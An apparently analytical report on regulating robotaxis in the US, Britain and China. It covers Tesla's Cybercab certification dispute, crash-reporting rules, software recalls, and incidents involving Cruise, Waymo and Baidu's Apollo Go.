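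| Driving with nobody at the wheel | State authorisation, based on Tesla's statements | DMV permits for driverless testing and then deployment | Authorisation against the "careful and competent" standard |
| Paying passengers | Covered by the same authorisation | Separate permit from the utilities commission | Separate permit from the transport ministry |
| Can the city refuse? | No | No | Yes, through its taxi licensing authority |

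#### The federal dispute

Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets every applicable federal standard, rather than applying for an exemption. NHTSA opened an investigation on 3 September 2026, the day the service began in Austin. It involves about 1,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Self-certification is the normal procedure, as Stan (2026) points out in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. The dispute is over whether it can be used for a car without the controls that the standards describe.

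A week later the agency ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million if it failed to respond fully and truthfully, according to Electrek's *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (2026). One request concerns the brake standard, which requires a foot control. Tesla will probably argue that a rule written for human drivers does not apply to a car designed to operate without one.

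NHTSA's own record makes that defence difficult. In a 2016 letter to Google, the agency accepted that software could count as the driver for some standards, but concluded that a car without a foot brake would need an exemption or a rule change. Its June 2026 proposal to drop the foot-brake requirement for vehicles without steering wheels also suggests that the requirement applies to them until the change is final. Tesla could reply that agencies sometimes amend a rule only to clarify it.

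Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reported that Tesla responded by the extended deadline of 30 October but marked its entire reply confidential. The public therefore can't judge how good the reply is. Zoox's application, by contrast, was in a public file on which anyone could comment.

Tesla's roughly 1,000 vehicles would have fitted under the cap of 2,500. Getting an exemption would have taken time and probably brought conditions like those on Zoox. The cap matters mainly because Tesla next wants to build Cybercabs by the million. Axios describes the company as betting that its reading of the rules will hold up or that Washington will change them first. The July rule on vehicles already built makes the bet safer, because NHTSA could later extend an exemption to Cybercabs that are on the road now.

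A Tesla executive said of NHTSA, "I feel like we have a partner there". Critics of regulators that promote the industry they oversee would expect such a remark. But the agency also opened an investigation on launch day and demanded sworn answers, which a thoroughly captured regulator would be unlikely to do.

#### Texas

To operate in Texas, Tesla needs a state authorisation, an emergency plan, insurance and a recorder in each car. It must also state that the Cybercab complies with federal law, so the federal dispute over compliance matters in Texas too. The state does not investigate compliance itself. If NHTSA found that the car violates the federal brake standard, one of the statements supporting Tesla's authorisation would be wrong, and Texas would have to decide whether to act. Austin could complain but could not stop the service.

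#### California

The Cybercab is poorly suited to California's first stage, testing with a driver, because it has no controls for the driver to take over. Tesla would have to fit temporary controls or gain test experience with another model that runs similar software. Tesla would then need the DMV's driverless testing and deployment permits, and the commission's permission to charge fares.

California also requires the vehicle to meet federal standards or have an exemption. The DMV has accepted a company's own certification that its vehicle meets those standards. In February 2023 it let Zoox carry employees on public roads in a vehicle with no steering wheel, more than three years before the company got its commercial exemption. The department could do the same for Tesla, but it would have good reason to wait while a federal investigation is open.

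#### Britain

Tesla could not certify the Cybercab under Britain's normal approval rules, which are written for cars with a steering control. The company would need either new technical rules or a special order, which the government can use to allow unusual vehicles on the road, often for trials. For full authorisation, Tesla would then have to satisfy the "careful and competent" test, accept legal responsibility for the driving and provide a licensed operator for journeys where nobody on board is in charge.

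That full system was still due in 2027, so a service in late 2026 would have to go through the pilot scheme. To sell rides in London, Tesla would need a passenger permit from the national government and the consent of Transport for London, even if its cars drove exactly as they do in Austin.

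## Monitoring and the power to stop a service

Once a service has started, officials need to know when its vehicles fail and be able to make the company correct the fault or stop. In the United States, the federal government collects crash reports and oversees recalls, but the power to withdraw a robotaxi company's permission to drive belongs mostly to the states. In China, the authorities that issue permits can also suspend them, and in spring 2026 they reportedly stopped issuing new ones nationwide.

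### What American companies have to report

On 29 June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring 108 companies to report certain crashes, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The order applies to self-driving vehicles, Level 3 cars and Level 2 driver assistance. It needed no new law because NHTSA already had the power to demand information about possible defects.

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers a crash if the software was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. A company has five days from learning of the crash to report it if:

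- someone died or went to hospital
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag inflated
- a vehicle needed towing (for Level 3 and above only).

Companies must include less serious crashes involving Level 3 or higher automation in a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. They must also report some crashes with less damage, such as those involving no other vehicle. The reporting period can begin with a press report or a customer's complaint, even if the company has not checked it. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully can face penalties of $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

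NHTSA publishes most of this information, but companies can ask it to keep three things confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Outsiders would need these details most to work out why the crash happened.

The totals are also easy to misread. NHTSA warns on its data page that several companies may report the same crash. The order doesn't require companies to report how far each fleet drives, so a rise in crashes may only mean that there are more cars on the road.

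#### The 2025 changes

The original order gave companies one day to report a serious crash, and the 2025 amendment extended that to five. The amendment also introduced the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* mentions earlier speculation that the new administration would repeal the order altogether.

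NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let developers move faster and "spend less time on unnecessary process", as quoted in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, replied that the government should strengthen the programme to give regulators the data they need. It objected most to the towing change, which does not affect robotaxis.

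For self-driving vehicles, the $1,000 threshold probably matters more, because regulators can tell much sooner from minor crashes than from deaths whether a fleet is getting worse. California limits the loss of data by collecting its own reports of any contact, however slight, but a company that operates only in other states may not face a similar rule.

The longer deadline made no difference in the best-known crash since the change. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, the last day allowed, according to NHTSA (2026). A less forthcoming company could have waited until then to tell the agency anything. But a short deadline doesn't guarantee an honest report. Cruise was subject to the one-day rule in 2023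 and still left out the most important fact about its crash.

The order runs for three years from its issue in April 2025. NHTSA has since asked for comments on extending and modifying the reporting, and Consumer Reports (2026) and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' association, responded in May 2026.

A more basic limitation is that the order covers only crashes, which it defines as impacts that cause, or allegedly cause, damage, injury or death. It does not require companies to report a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus or blocks a fire engine without touching anything. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt for the school bus investigation the agency opened in October 2025.

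### Recalls by software update

American law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to tell NHTSA and fix it free of charge. If the agency suspects a defect that the manufacturer has not admitted, it can open an investigation and eventually order a recall. Owners of ordinary cars get a letter asking them to take the car to a dealer, and many never do. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can send a fix to every car over the air, which Electrek (2026) compares to a smartphone update.

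The company may therefore finish the repair before the recall officially exists. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form that Waymo submitted about its cars passing school buses, gives this sequence:

1. On 30 October 2025 an internal safety committee decided to send out a software correction without waiting for the next regular release.
2. Between 5 and 17 November Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles.
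3. On 2 December a second internal board compared the problem with how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to conduct a recall.
4. On 10 December Waymo submitted the report.

By then the cars had been running the new software for more than three weeks. There were no owners to notify or repairs to schedule. The recall mainly created a public record of the defect and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check.

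NHTSA still follows up on recalls with a schedule suited to owners bringing in their cars gradually over several years. After a later Waymo recall, over construction zones, it asked for eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones. But a robotaxi operator can repair its whole fleet within a fortnight, and the share of cars repaired does not show whether the repair works.

A recall also doesn't take a robotaxi off the road. Waymo needs no federal permit for its current cars, so NHTSA has no permit to suspend. Officials usually need a state permit system like California's to stop a service quickly.

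### Cruise, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over towards the kerb, as its designers had intended after a minor collision. As it moved, it dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

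Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that the staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV said it had seen only the first part of the video and had learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

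Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars in November to change how they behaved after a crash. Besides the $1.5 million it agreed to pay NHTSA, the company paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. It never resumed paid driverless rides. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need.

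The suspension slowed Cruise and probably contributed to General Motors' decision. The case that it slowed self-driving vehicles in California is much weaker, because Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand there. Waymo may even have benefited, because officials had shown that they could remove one company without shutting down the whole industry. In GrowSF's polls, support for driverless passenger services in San Francisco was much higher in July 2025 than in the month before the crash. The suspension may have had nothing to do with that rise, but there was no lasting local backlash.

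If California had been able to use only recalls and fines, Cruise could have updated its software in November and kept operating, and the fines for misleading officials would have been small compared with what General Motors was spending. A stricter rule, such as the automatic ban during investigations that most British respondents supported, would have stopped the cars about three weeks sooner. More testing before launch might not have helped, because few test programmes would have included a pedestrian trapped under the car after someone else had hit her.

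### Waymo and the school buses, 2025–26

Drivers in most American states must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo had also programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to the recall report, a software release that reached most cars in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars stopped for a bus, calculated that they were in its way and drove past it while its stop arm was still out.

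The first known case of a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus was on 22 September, in Atlanta. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, later documented 19 violations, including one while a pupil was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Five of these happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to assure it that certain software updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so these violations don't prove that it had failed. The company said it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

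The violations continued in the new year, and by mid-January the district had confirmed 24, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't issue rules or penalties, described one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers passed the same bus.

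This failure was partly due to human error, and recalling the driving software does little to prevent a remote worker from giving the wrong answer. Waymo would also have to change how it trains its staff or what it lets them decide.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal, most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. The review will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so the problem may have become rarer. None of the incidents in the recall report involved a collision.

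Oversight did not slow Waymo here, since the company kept adding cities throughout. It also did little to protect public confidence in Waymo. Much the same would probably have happened under lighter rules, because Waymo had written and installed its correction before it decided on a recall, and the most useful monitoring came from the school district's cameras. Larger fines are an obvious alternative, as the existing ones are tiny. Texas courts can fine a driver up to $2,000 for repeatedly passing school buses. At that rate, all 24 Austin violations would have cost Waymo $48,000.

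A stricter but limited rule, ordering Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, could have done more. The school district had asked Waymo to do this, and the January incident happened during the morning pick-up. Waymo would have lost a small share of its rides in Austin under such an order. No Texas official was in a good position to issue one, because the state could not enforce its new authorisation system until May 2026.

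### The flooded road in San Antonio, April 2026

During heavy rain on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and kept going. The flood carried it into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). No one was hurt.

The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if there was a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes the new limits as an interim remedy, with the final one still in development. When NHTSA acknowledged the report, it reminded Waymo that the company had to amend it once it could describe the final remedy (NHTSA, 2026).

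Waymo also suspended its San Antonio service for weeks, its longest shutdown up to then. By 13 May the cars were back on the road but not yet picking up passengers, according to The Washington Times (2026). In October Waymo opened the service to anyone in the city with its app.

Adoption in San Antonio slowed briefly, mostly because of Waymo's own decision. The company would probably have done the same without a regulator, since losing a car in a creek is expensive and makes the national news. Mandatory oversight is likely to matter more for failures that put much less at stake commercially, as when a car passed a school bus and nobody was hurt.

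Stricter rules could have been worse in this case. An order grounding every affected car until the final remedy was ready would have stopped service in Phoenix and Los Angeles on dry days because of a fault that matters only in floods. Restricting the cars by weather and location dealt with most of the danger and disrupted service much less. But such restrictions depend on forecasts and maps, and a flash flood may appear where neither predicted one.

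### A ban limited to freeways

California took a similarly narrow approach in November 2026. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after cars drove into closed construction zones. A recall followed, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the cars could fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Freeway service resumed later in the year.

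On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". To return, the company must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The department has set no date for a decision.

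Waymo continued to offer rides on ordinary streets. The DMV's order also led the company to stop using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that at the end of the month the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

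The ban has made some trips slower or impossible, but it is also the best example of how a permit lets a regulator control when a service resumes, which a recall does not. After the summer recall, Waymo could decide for itself when its cars were ready to return to freeways, but now it has to persuade the DMV first. The department waited until earlier restrictions and corrections had failed. Nobody was injured in the meantime, though for construction workers that was partly luck.

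### The Wuhan failure, March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). At least 100 cars had stopped, some in fast traffic, and passengers were stuck for hours. The police said nobody was injured, although online videos appeared to show other vehicles running into the back of stationary robotaxis, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). The police blamed a suspected "system failure", which could mean a lost network connection, a faulty update or a broken server.

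Three national agencies, including the industry ministry, then called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to carry out reviews. China also stopped issuing new permits, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Companies could not expand their fleets, start new pilots or enter more cities, and Apollo Go's Wuhan service was suspended during the investigation. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

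Some cities have since started issuing permits again. The developer Momenta received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. In Wuhan, Apollo Go was still preparing a staged return in November.

Oversight slowed adoption more clearly here than in the other cases, because the reported pause also affected companies whose cars had kept moving. Investors seem to have expected limited damage. Baidu's shares fell 3.9 per cent and its rivals' fell less, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). It is unknown whether the pause protected public confidence, because there is no comparable polling in Wuhan from before and after the failure.

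Chinese officials could have responded more lightly by suspending only Apollo Go, and only in Wuhan. Waymo's cars had a smaller breakdown of this kind in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, and the company resumed service the next day. But if officials had limited their response to one company in one city, other companies might have kept expanding without checking whether a single fault could stop their own fleets. A stricter response would have suspended every robotaxi service in the country, including those that had shown no sign of the problem.

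China's existing rules would not have helped much that night. At the national minimum of one remote operator for every three driverless taxis, 100 stalled cars would have had about 33 operators, so two-thirds would have had to wait even if every connection had worked. Before a company adds more cars, regulators could require it to rehearse a failure of its whole system and show how quickly it can clear the roads.

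The order for local reviews also has a weakness, because the reviewing city governments had issued the permits themselves and had an incentive to find their own services safe.

### Public demands and the law

Large majorities in the American and British polls wanted the five safeguards in the table below. The British entries mostly describe powers in the Automated Vehicles Act, which will not be fully in force until the second half of 2027. The Chinese entries describe the 2021 national rules for tests and demonstrations and the 2023 guidance on passenger services. Chinese cities often add their own rules.

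| Demand | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of all collisions | Partly required. The federal order leaves out many minor crashes, but California collects them. The federal threshold is disputed. | Not yet settled. Ministers can require companies to share safety data, but the detailed rules are unfinished. | Partly required. Companies must report serious crashes within 24 hours. |
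| Fines | Required by law for late or false reports and for failing to carry out a recall. A general federal fine for malfunctions does not exist and is disputed. | The Act allows fines for breaking the conditions of an authorisation. | No single national system for robotaxis. Authorities can suspend or withdraw permits. |
| Data for investigators | Required when NHTSA or the NTSB demands it. | Required under the Act, which creates specialist inspectors with power to obtain evidence. | Required. Vehicles must store at least 90 seconds of data from before a crash. |
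| Independent testing | Not required. Companies certify their own vehicles. Disputed in several states. | Partly required. Officials must approve the vehicle, but the Act does not demand a separate outside test. | Required before road tests, by an approved outside body. |
| Explanation of a vehicle's actions | Not required routinely. A recall report must describe the defect. | No duty to explain each incident to the public. Inspectors will report on those they investigate. | Companies must give the authorities an analysis after a serious crash, but need not publish it. |

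Investigators' access to data is the demand that the law meets most fully, and the least disputed. Few companies argue that crash investigators should work without the recordings, though they may dispute what the public can see.

US policy is furthest from public opinion on independent testing. China's example suggests that such testing is useful but limited. An outside body can check on a test track how one car responds to a pedestrian or a red light. It would probably not discover a fault in the central systems that could stop 100 cars at once, and it cannot test software that a company has not yet written. Waymo's school bus problem began with a routine update, years after its cars first carried passengers. To catch a fault like that, the outside body would have to repeat its tests after major updates, and regulators would have to decide which updates are major.

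American recall reports sometimes provide the explanation that people want. In its school bus report, Waymo explained in a few sentences what the software was trying to do and why it made the wrong choice. In its flood report, it described the defect in one sentence and left the space for the cause blank. A company has to write such a report only after it or NHTSA has determined that there is a safety defect, so if a robotaxi does something alarming once and causes no damage, its passengers may never find out why.
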